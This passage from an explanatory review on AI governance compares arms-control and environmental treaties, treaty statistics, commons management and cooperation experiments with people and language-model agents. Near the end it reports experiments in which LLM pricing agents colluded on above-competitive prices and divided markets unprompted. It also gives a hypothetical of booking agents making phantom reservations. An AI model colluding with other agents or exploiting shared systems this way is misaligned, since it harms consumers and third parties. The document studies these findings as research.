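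The lack of inspections also made it hard for honest members to prove that they were complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the United States was still running a secret programme. Inspections might have corrected that belief, although Soviet leaders might have continued their own programme anyway.

Inspections for biological weapons would have been difficult to design. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stock before a visit and regrow it from a frozen sample. A right to inspect also does little if nobody uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, but none has done so.

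No country admits to having biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention may have helped make them unacceptable. It is hard to know how many of its 189 members would have wanted these weapons without it. Its record is strong evidence that a treaty without inspections cannot restrain a powerful state that thinks cheating is worthwhile.

### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, and members later tightened this to an almost complete ban.

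A country that refused to join the Montreal Protocol could keep using cheap CFCs and still benefit from the ozone layer that others protected. Yet some countries gained by cutting CFCs even if nobody else did. The United States was one of them, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its government estimated at the time that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $20 billion, and that doing so alone would bring benefits of more than $1 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

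Substitutes for CFCs made cooperation easier. The American company DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could develop and sell replacements, and it had more to gain from a worldwide ban than from an American one that left its foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also barred members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with non-members. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 richer members paid into a fund to help them switch. The fund has since spent several billion dollars.

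Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by staying outside a treaty whose members restrict trade with outsiders, but would lose $20 million a year if every other country joined. Joining pays once members account for more than half of its trade. Paying each member $5 million a year lowers this tipping point to a quarter. Every country that joins makes it more expensive for the others to stay out, so such a treaty can grow by itself after a difficult start. The Montreal Protocol now includes every member of the United Nations.

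Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, and scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018 atmospheric measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell. When Russia could not meet its deadline in the 1990s, other members helped pay to close its factories instead of expelling it from the treaty.

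Members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. In 2022 scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. No other major environmental treaty has been this successful, but the protocol's members were giving up chemicals they could replace.

### How advanced AI compares

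The table compares the cases on five features that affect whether restraint lasts. The entries are rough judgements.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Battleships | Biological weapons | CFCs | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Two with most warheads, nine in all | Five | Potentially dozens | Few producers, users everywhere | A few leading companies in two countries, perhaps more later |
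| Visibility | High for missiles, low for warheads | High for ships, lower for their tonnage | Low | High in the air, lower for factories | High for large sites, low for what they compute |
| Value of a lead | Great at first, small once rivals can retaliate | Moderate | Doubtful | Almost none | Disputed, possibly decisive |
| Substitutes | Alliances and other weapons | Cruisers and aircraft | Other weapons | Good and affordable | Specialised AI for many civilian uses |
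| Time to respond | Days to years | Years | Weeks or months | Years | Hours to months |

The small number of leading developers favours an agreement on AI. The United States and China are clearly ahead, and they have begun to discuss AI risks. Katzke and Futerman expect that only well-resourced states with control over chips and data centres could build superintelligence first. Zaidi and Dafoe see a disadvantage compared with the 1940s, when governments controlled nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, the knowledge is widespread, and the barriers to entry are lower. Governments would have to restrain their own companies as well as one another, much as they did with chemical producers under the Montreal Protocol.

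Analysts disagree most about whether outsiders could see enough of AI development to inspect it. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI, and they argue that it would probably be too large to keep secret. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a more cautious argument by the researcher Mauricio Baker. He thinks verifying AI agreements may be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the necessary methods in advance.

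Zaidi and Dafoe think nuclear activity is easier to verify than AI development, partly because other countries can detect nuclear tests without permission. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) calls methods for verifying AI "largely speculative". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) surveys the available methods and concludes that most are not yet technically mature.

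The two sides are partly discussing different tasks. Satellites can find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, just as attachés could find a battleship, but they cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. A photograph of a fermentation tank has the same limit, because it does not show what is growing inside. An agreement to limit the number of chips or large sites would therefore be much easier to check than one that allowed large sites but banned particular uses of them.

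AI development may also become harder to detect. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given system every year, a system that now needs a 1,000-megawatt site would need about 31 megawatts after five years and about 1 megawatt after ten. Limits on computing power would have to keep falling to have the same effect, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites.

The value of a lead in AI is another reason for pessimism about restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful. *Why AGI is not like climate change* adds that overfishing eventually shrinks the catch that motivates it, but a lead in AI may keep growing. It also accepts, as Katzke and Futerman do, that a racing country could lose control of what it builds.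 Restraint would then be in each country's own interest, as cutting CFCs was for the United States. Governments would need convincing evidence of the danger, and they may have to decide before AI provides any as clear as Hiroshima.

Substitutes can help or harm an agreement. Replacements for CFCs removed the reason to cheat, but cruisers gave navies another way to compete under the Washington treaty. Katzke and Futerman suggest that several specialised AI systems might together bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI, so countries could give up the most general systems and still get some of the medicines and productivity gains that AI might provide. Specialised systems would not substitute for a decisive military advantage, though. Finke also warns that a limit on computing power would not stop progress, because companies would continue to improve their algorithms and training data.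 Those improvements could give companies a way to compete despite an AI agreement, as cruisers did for navies.

Countries would have much less time to respond than they did in the 1930s. Finke recommends requiring four months' notice to leave an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. Four months is short for a treaty, but a little over a quarter of the 86 international agreements in one study had shorter notice periods. A country that already had the chips could break the agreement much faster by changing what they were computing. Rivals would then get no warning from construction times and would need continuous monitoring.

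Advanced AI has few leading actors, which helped the naval treaties, but it also involves some of the hidden activity that undermined the biological weapons treaty. It may also offer a greater reward for cheating than any of the other technologies. The Montreal Protocol is the least similar case, although its methods could still be useful. The countries that control the supply of advanced chips could deny them to countries outside an agreement and share the benefits of AI with those that joined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* mentions one such proposal, "NPT+", which would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules for its use and a share in its benefits.

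### Pausing development and keeping a permanent ban

An agreement could slow AI development until researchers know how to make advanced systems safe, or it could prohibit something for as long as civilisation lasts. A permanent ban would have to survive every change of government and every invention that makes cheating easier, while a pause would have to last only until it had achieved its purpose.

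The naval treaties are the best guide to a pause. They restrained the next generation of a known technology for a fixed period, and countries largely kept to them while they lasted. The Baruch Plan would also have restrained a technology that the Soviet Union was still developing, and its failure shows how hard it is to agree on a pause when one side is already ahead. The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol have no end dates, so they are more relevant to permanent restraint.

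Finke examined how eight treaties and treaty systems can end, and found that none specifies what would count as achieving its purpose. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. Finke proposes a five-year AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely resuming development. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could prepare in advance to expand as soon as the limits ended.

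Assadi asks about permanent restraint. If a practice gives an advantage that almost no one wants anybody to use, a ban on it has to last as long as the advantage does. The NPT has been in force since 1970, so its record is little evidence of whether a treaty can last that long. A treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 57% chance of surviving 56 years but only a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. With a yearly risk of 0.1%, those chances would be 95% and 37%. We can barely distinguish between these two treaties from a 56-year record.

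The yearly risk could also change. It probably fell under the Montreal Protocol, because companies closed their CFC factories and lost interest in reopening them. It may rise under the Biological Weapons Convention as biotechnology gets cheaper. Under a permanent limit on AI, the risk could fall if people came to prefer the permitted systems, or rise if the forbidden ones became easier to build in secret each year.

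### Why famous cases can mislead

Historians write about these four cases because something dramatic happened in them, so they are not a fair sample. Few books cover treaties that made little difference, or weapons that no one built because governments quietly lost interest. A list of well-known cases can therefore exaggerate both how often restraint succeeds and how dramatically it fails.

A more serious problem is that governments choose which treaties to sign. They tend to sign those that are easy to keep or check, so good compliance may show only that a treaty required little. Governments have made almost no arms control agreements on drones or cyberweapons, partly because these technologies share the features that led Vaynman and Volpe to place AI in a "dead zone". AI may resemble cyberweapons more than battleships, but there is no famous cyberweapons treaty to study.

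Writers can also pick the case that suits their argument, such as the ozone layer to support an AI treaty or Biopreparat to oppose one. Less familiar examples help guard against this. In 1899 governments agreed at The Hague not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When they tried to renew the ban in 1907, several major powers refused, and aircraft were bombing cities within a decade. Averaging over many treaties also helps, but it too leaves out the agreements that governments never signed.

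## Statistical studies of treaties and shared resources

Studies that pool many agreements depend less on any one famous success or failure. Their results are discouraging for most kinds of treaty and more hopeful for communities that share forests, fisheries or irrigation water. In both fields the participants chose their own rules, so it is hard to tell what effect the rules had.

### A synthesis of 224 treaty studies

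*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic review of what treaties achieve. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries. Only 82 of these studies reported enough detail to be pooled, and they supplied 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties. The review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, listed comparisons by policy area, enforcement and number of member countries in advance, which left less room to select striking results later.

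The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team made them comparable by converting each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). If a treaty appears to cut pollution by 4% and the standard error is 2 percentage points, Z is 2, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance. Four times as much data would typically halve the standard error and raise Z to 4, even though the estimated cut in pollution would still be 4%. A high Z is therefore good evidence that an effect exists, but a poor guide to its size.

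Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some of this difference may come from the data, since economists have yearly trade figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while security researchers have only a few wars and weapons programmes. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, accept that many treaties outside trade and finance may simply lack rigorous studies. An average effect near zero is also compatible with individual successes such as the Montreal Protocol.

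Some treaties even coincided with harm. Members of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit because they expect few consequences for breaking them. But every UN member except the United States has joined this convention, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with members, and the harm may have had other causes.

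Newer work supports the exception for trade. *Does the WTO promote trade?* combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the World Trade Organization and its predecessor. The estimates show a positive effect on trade on average, though they depend strongly on each study's methods. The analysis found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

### Enforcement, group size and timing

Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design feature associated with better results. Enforcement means that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without formal enforcement. A likely reason is that a country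 can answer a new tariff with one of its own. AI rivals could similarly retaliate by withholding chips or market access, but only while neither had a decisive lead.

A treaty penalty deters little if other governments are unwilling to apply it. Kaplow (2015) argues that governments punish breaches of nuclear non-proliferation rules selectively, after considering which related treaties and organisations the violator belongs to. These memberships help them judge how likely punishment is to work and how much the violation will harm them.

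Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better, perhaps because each additional country can raise objections that weaken the text. Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five, and an agreement between the leading AI powers could start with a group that small. But he also suggests that small groups may do well because their members already think alike, which would be less true of the United States and China.

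Treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing. Hoffman reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that effects were much smaller after ratification and absent after entry into force. He and Poirier infer that negotiation influences governments more than legal obligation does. The same pattern would appear if governments tended to sign treaties when they had already begun to change their behavior.

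### Why treaty members are not a fair sample

Governments prefer treaties that are easy for them to keep, so a treaty that changes nothing can still appear effective. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want nuclear weapons, and a treaty against them has no effect on any country's behavior. The other 80 countries all join, and so do four of the 20. If half of the countries that want weapons try to build them, two of the 84 members try (2.4%), compared with eight of the 16 outsiders (50%). In a simple comparison, the treaty would appear to reduce the rate of attempts about twentyfold.

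Selection can also hide a treaty's benefit. Countries with the worst overfishing have the most reason to join a fishing treaty, so members may have fewer fish than non-members even if the treaty helps. The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem, because governments may accept penalties only in treaties they expect to obey.

Comparing each country with its own past avoids some of these difficulties, but a long-term trend can then look like an effect of the treaty. Several studies found that human rights improved after countries ratified human rights treaties. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that these improvements may reflect such trends. If a country's score was already rising by one point a year and continues to do so, its average over the five years after ratification will be five points higher than over the five years before, even if the treaty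 had no effect.

Researchers could correct for selection more easily if they knew why governments join treaties. *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties* (Herzog, 2025) finds five rival explanations: national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits available only to members, and domestic politics. Existing research does not settle which matter most.

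### Estimating the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Statistical studies disagree about whether the NPT has restrained its members. *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and they did so in secret, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's conclusion.

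Countries also joined for different reasons. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined because of pressure from allies or the offer of civilian nuclear technology. In a few countries, later leaders may have regretted a predecessor's signature but feared that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. The treaty restrains only the second and third groups, but countries in all three have reason to claim they never wanted the weapons.

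Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016. They used observable characteristics to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then compared members with non-members that looked about equally likely to join. In the example with 100 countries, a perfect version of this method would compare the four members that wanted weapons with the 16 non-members that wanted them. Half of each group tried to build weapons, so the treaty's apparent benefit would disappear.

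The benefit remained in the real data. Fuhrmann and Lupu put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members, about a sixth as high. The method cannot match countries on ambitions they kept secret, and CSIS thinks the causal question may be unanswerable. But Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. This is fairly good evidence that the treaty restrained some countries, and it is hard to reconcile with the synthesis's finding that security treaties have no effect on average.

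Comparing members with outsiders could even understate the treaty's benefit. If the treaty kept one country from building a bomb, that country's neighbours had less reason to want one, including those that never joined.

### How communities govern a commons

People have made agreements similar to treaties on a much smaller scale for centuries. Many concern a commons, a resource such as a fishery or forest that many people use and anyone can deplete. Its users face the same temptation as Scott Alexander's fish farmers, who each gained by polluting a shared lake. Until the 1980s, many scholars assumed that users could not solve this problem themselves and recommended government control or private ownership.

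The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a resource often manage to prevent its overuse. She drew on a database of case studies at Indiana University. The arrangements that lasted had no particular rule in common, but Ostrom identified eight broader principles behind them.

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) checked these principles against 91 later studies and 77 individual cases, and split three of the principles in two. The table gives the number of communities that managed their resource successfully when each condition was present and when it was absent. The totals differ because many studies did not mention every condition.

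| Principle in plain words | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
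| 4a. Monitors watch the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. Outside governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Small groups work within larger organisations | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

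At least twice as many cases supported each principle as contradicted it. The association was statistically significant at the 5% level for all but the last principle, which was significant only at the 10% level.

The evidence was strongest for monitors who are accountable to the people using the resource. In Nepal's Jylachitti Forest, villagers hired two guards, paid them from household contributions and supervised their work. In nearby Dhulkhel Forest, local authorities paid the guards, users did not supervise them, and too much timber was disappearing by the end of the study. Some communities can monitor use with little extra effort. Farmers in one Peruvian irrigation system water a single section of land at a time, so everyone can see who is taking water.

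These are still correlations. A community that cooperates well may be better both at making rules and at protecting its forest. A researcher who knows that the community succeeded may also describe its rules more favorably. Causation can also run in the other direction. In a study of 95 forest systems in India, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forest was in trouble.

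Other critics, Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, argued that the principles leave out a more basic condition, which is that the members of Ostrom's successful communities were vulnerable to one another. Several studies also found that cooperation weakened when nearby markets made users less dependent on the resource.

### Applying the principles to rivals with AI

Cox and colleagues studied only communities, so they could not say whether the principles work on a larger scale. They thought it plausible that several would, including proportional benefits, dispute settlement and participation in making the rules. Monitoring and graduated penalties look like the most useful principles for states or companies with advanced AI to copy, because neither requires the parties to like each other.

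The treaty synthesis seems to contradict this, since it found no detectable effect from oversight and transparency procedures. One possible explanation is that much treaty oversight consists of reading reports that governments write about themselves, whereas a village guard can catch a thief in the act and the village can then fine him. An AI agreement would be more like the village's system if its inspectors answered to all the parties, could visit data centres, and could trigger a penalty that somebody was willing to impose.

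Graduated penalties suit breaches that do limited damage. A company that filed a late report might pay a fine, while one that repeatedly blocked inspectors might lose access to new chips. Starting with small penalties also stops a false alarm from destroying the agreement, as it would under grim trigger. Penalties of any size are useless against a cheat with a decisive lead, so an agreement would also need physical obstacles to the worst breaches.

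Clear membership is harder to keep in AI development than in a village fishery. Villagers can usually recognise an outsider's boat, but cheaper methods of building AI could bring in dozens of new developers, so the original members could keep every promise and still fail to limit the technology. A few leading companies could all help write the rules, but billions of people affected by those rules could not. Settling disputes quickly and cheaply often relies on a court that both sides accept, and powerful states can ignore a court. Companies answer to governments, but those governments might treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal cartel, which would violate Ostrom's seventh principle.

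Mutual vulnerability may matter most. A fisher who ruins the lake also ruins his own livelihood. A state that expects to win an AI race does not see itself as similarly vulnerable unless it fears losing control of the AI it builds.

### Base rates and an agreement that must not fail

Hoffman and colleagues estimated average effects, so their work does not provide a base rate, which here would be the percentage of treaties that succeed. The 53 treaties they studied are also a tiny and unrepresentative share of the more than 250,000 that exist, and none of them limited advanced AI. The average is most useful as a reason for doubt when someone treats signing a treaty as the solution or proposes a treaty with no enforcement.

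Average success is also too low a standard if one breach could be disastrous. Suppose five powers sign an AI treaty that lowers each one's yearly chance of a serious breach from 6% to 1%. This would be a large effect, about as large as the one Fuhrmann and Lupu found. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 20 years would still be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Lowering that chance to 5% would require cutting each power's yearly risk to about 0.05%.

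Showing with 95% confidence from past records that the risk is this low would take about 6,000 member-years without a breach. The NPT has accumulated more member-years than that, but its record includes breaches, and many of its members would never have sought a bomb even without the treaty. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence of how the few powers that could lead an AI race would behave.

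## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Governments choose which treaties to sign, so the treaty record rarely shows what effect a rule had. In an experiment, the researcher imposes the rule and can have the same people play a game with and without it. Economists have tested cooperation this way for decades, mostly with students. Computer scientists now run similar games with AI agents.

### Paying to punish

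Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students into groups of four. In each round a student received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but left its contributor 0.6 worse off. Each student earned 32 if everyone contributed everything and 20 if nobody contributed. A student who kept all 20 tokens while the other three contributed everything earned 44.

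The students played ten rounds like this and ten in which they could also pay to punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%. The first point cost the punisher one token, and ten points cost 30. If all three contributors bought one point each against a lone free rider, his earnings fell from 44 to 30.8, less than he would have earned by contributing. But someone who cared only about money would never buy a point in the last round, or against people he was unlikely to meet again. Selfish players who expected this would contribute nothing in any version of the game.

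| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, all rounds | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 1.9 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 3.2 | 17.0 | 18.2 |

The theory of repeated games predicts that cooperation will unravel backwards from a known last round. With punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups still contributed all 20 tokens in that round. In one of these groups, all four members contributed nothing in the last round without punishment and all their tokens in the last round with it.

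Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. Free riding annoyed contributors enough that they paid to punish it, and they punished the worst offenders hardest. In the fixed groups, a student who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received a mean of 6.8 punishment points. Potential free riders believed the threat because punishers did not first check whether they would gain from punishing.

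Voters and leaders can be angry too, so governments may sometimes punish a broken AI agreement even when doing so hurts them. However, the experimenters guaranteed that every punishment worked, and students never learned who had punished them. A country that cut off a rival's chips could face retaliation. If governments or companies left enforcement to AI agents, they would also have to make the agents willing to punish at a loss, because an agent that only maximised its owner's income would not be.

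### A danger that everyone shares

Preventing a disaster differs from paying for a shared project because a group that falls slightly short may lose everything. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues turned this problem into a game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Each of six students started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. They kept their remaining money if the account reached €120, and otherwise lost it with a probability they knew from the start.

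A fair share was €20, which left €20 to keep. The table compares that with what a player would keep on average if nobody contributed. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of losing everything after failure | Average kept if nobody contributes | Kept if all pay a fair share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
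| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the players were better off on average keeping their money, so failure was unsurprising. At 90%, success would have left everyone with five times as much money as failure, yet half of the groups still narrowly missed the target. The players had no way to penalize anyone who paid too little.

Every group in the experiment knew the risk it faced, but governments may disagree about the danger from advanced AI. In the RAND race model, such disagreement can lead even the more worried government to accelerate.

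### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A shared danger can still help a group cooperate if everyone knows where it starts. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found that a known threshold for disaster made cooperation almost certain, even when the amount of damage was uncertain. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain.

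A follow-up experiment in 2014 measured how much uncertainty was too much. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes it in detail. Groups of ten people bought chips that stood for cuts in emissions. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip paid each member of the group €0.05, and everyone lost €15 if the group's total fell short of the threshold. Before buying, the players could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

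With a known threshold of 150, the players faced a coordination game like the stag hunt. Each could buy ten cheap chips and five expensive ones for a total of €6. A player who expected the others to do this did best by doing the same, because holding back would cost €15.

Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. One more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. With the €0.05 payment, the buyer gets back €0.20, so no selfish player will pay €1 for the chip, even though it returns €2 to the group. The uncertainty has turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. By the same arithmetic, an expensive chip is worth its price to a selfish player only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips.

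| Where the threshold could lie | Approximate return to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether this held when people could watch one another over time. In their version of Milinski's game, 240 people played in 40 groups, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group failed. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster when they knew the threshold was $120, but only a 42% chance when it could be anywhere between $0 and $240. People still cooperated under this uncertainty, with contributions falling only from $119 to about $101.

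Some of the groups received an unexpected warning halfway through. Narrowing the range to between $84 and $156 did not help. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of escape to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version the increase was not statistically significant. Each of these last ten groups could have made itself completely safe if every member had paid $22 in total, $2 more than a fair share of the expected threshold, but only two groups collected enough.

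This is discouraging for AI because nobody knows how capable a system would have to be before its makers lost control of it, or how much computing power it would take to build such a system. A warning would help only if it placed that point within a narrow range, and it might come too late. The games also leave out the temptation to race, since players who contributed little saved money but gained no lead over the others.

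Rivals can respond by setting a threshold themselves. Hurlstone and colleagues point to the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions gave countries a reason to cooperate that did not depend on a natural threshold. An AI treaty could similarly limit computing power and penalise anyone who used more. Everyone would know the limit, though it might be set at the wrong level.

### AI agents sharing a fishery

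In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), in which AI agents manage a shared resource. The agents are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The resource is a fishing lake, a pasture, or a river that factories pollute, and the arithmetic is the same in all three versions. *Theory of Scene*, which uses a version without discussion among the agents, sets out the rules. The lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to 100. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below five, and the game lasts at most 12 months.

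Five agents can each take 10 units a month without shrinking the stock. If each takes 11 instead, the stock at the start of the month falls from 100 to 90, then to 70 and 30, and the fishery collapses in the fourth month. The agents catch 195 units in total, when taking 10 each would have brought them at least 600.

Few of the models in the original study managed this. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of fishing, and *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) notes that larger commercial models sustained the resource more often. These results suggested that cooperation would improve as models became more capable.

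Later experiments make it less certain that better reasoning leads to cooperation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites studies in which it did not reliably do so, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by coordinating. A model that reasons well can work out that overfishing will empty the lake, but also that it gains if it keeps fishing while the others hold back.

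How well punishment works also depends on the model. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, 2025) let agents copy successful peers and punish those who broke the group's norms. The simulation reproduced key findings from studies of people, but some models sustained cooperation better than others.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents wrote and voted on their own rules for a GovSim fishery. Self-government raised the chance that all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when the lake could not feed all of them. Software put the adopted rules into effect, whereas Ostrom's villagers had to enforce their own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that agents can write useful rules than that they would keep promises nobody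 enforced.

### Copying the agents that earn most

People may replace a cooperative agent with one that earns more. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested this kind of selection with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They told each model to be either collective or selfish, using words such as "altruistic" and "opportunistic". The model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a computer program, which produced 9,216 programs across three games: a public-goods game, a collective-risk game and a shared resource.

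A simulated population of 512 users then chose among the models and the two attitudes. Users compared their earnings with those of randomly chosen peers and tended to copy whoever had earned more. The pressure to copy was mild, as a user whose peer scored 0.2 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 had about a 55% chance of copying the peer. In larger groups, selfish agents still took over and left the population with poor results.

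The public-goods game shows why group size matters. A contributor gives up 1 and the group shares 2, so the contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Agents also saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. One defection is easy to notice among four players but hard to notice among 64, so the threat of retaliation is weaker in the larger group.

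These results support the argument that selection can defeat good intentions. Each agent did roughly what its user asked, and the users drifted towards asking for selfishness because selfish agents did better. But the agents could not talk, build reputations or punish individuals, and the researchers used small models and limited their reasoning to save money. Willis and colleagues say their simulation shows where selection would lead, but not how quickly. The simulation is a better guide to millions of anonymous shopping or booking agents than to two governments that know each other well.

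Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which pricing agents based on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. In another experiment, agents that sold several goods divided the markets between them. A test that counted only the agents' own earnings would score both as successful cooperation.

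### Cooperation as a property of the whole system

Trivedi and colleagues argue from cases like these that once many agents adapt to one another, good performance is an "equilibrium property of the coupled system" that no single agent's design can guarantee. They call today's usual way of building AI solipsistic because it treats the world as a fixed source of feedback that does not react to the AI.

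In the standard mathematics of training, an action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation with a fixed probability. Once developers release a system, people, institutions and other machines change their behaviour in response, which changes those probabilities. Exploiting a pattern more aggressively gives others more reason to break it. In Trivedi and colleagues' example, three restaurant-booking systems make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, pricing software raises prices, and the evening ends with empty tables and hundreds of people unable to eat, even though every system has done its job.

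One objection is that a superintelligent system could predict these reactions. They reply that a new technology creates situations with no past data, that people react to predictions about them, and that there are too many possible combinations to model. Even a perfect forecast would not make people accept decisions in which they had no say. This shows that prediction has limits, but people also predict each other badly and still cooperate a good deal. Their case is therefore stronger against a method of building superintelligence than against superintelligence itself, since a developer could also train AI among other agents that adapt, as Trivedi and colleagues recommend.

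Another objection is that competition will reward cooperative AI, because users will abandon systems that behave badly. They answer that selection favours cooperation only when the same recognisable partners meet repeatedly, can build reputations and punish cheats, and have time to adapt before the damage is done. Commercial agents are often anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or operate them through shell companies. This answer applies less to rival states, which can recognise each other and expect to meet again unless one of them wins outright.

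They also consider the view that one well-aligned system would be safer than many interacting ones. They reply that a single system would still have to deal with people and institutions that adapt to it, and that nothing would be left to correct it if its goals were slightly wrong. But a single system could suppress much of that adaptation, so it might remain stable without serving people well.

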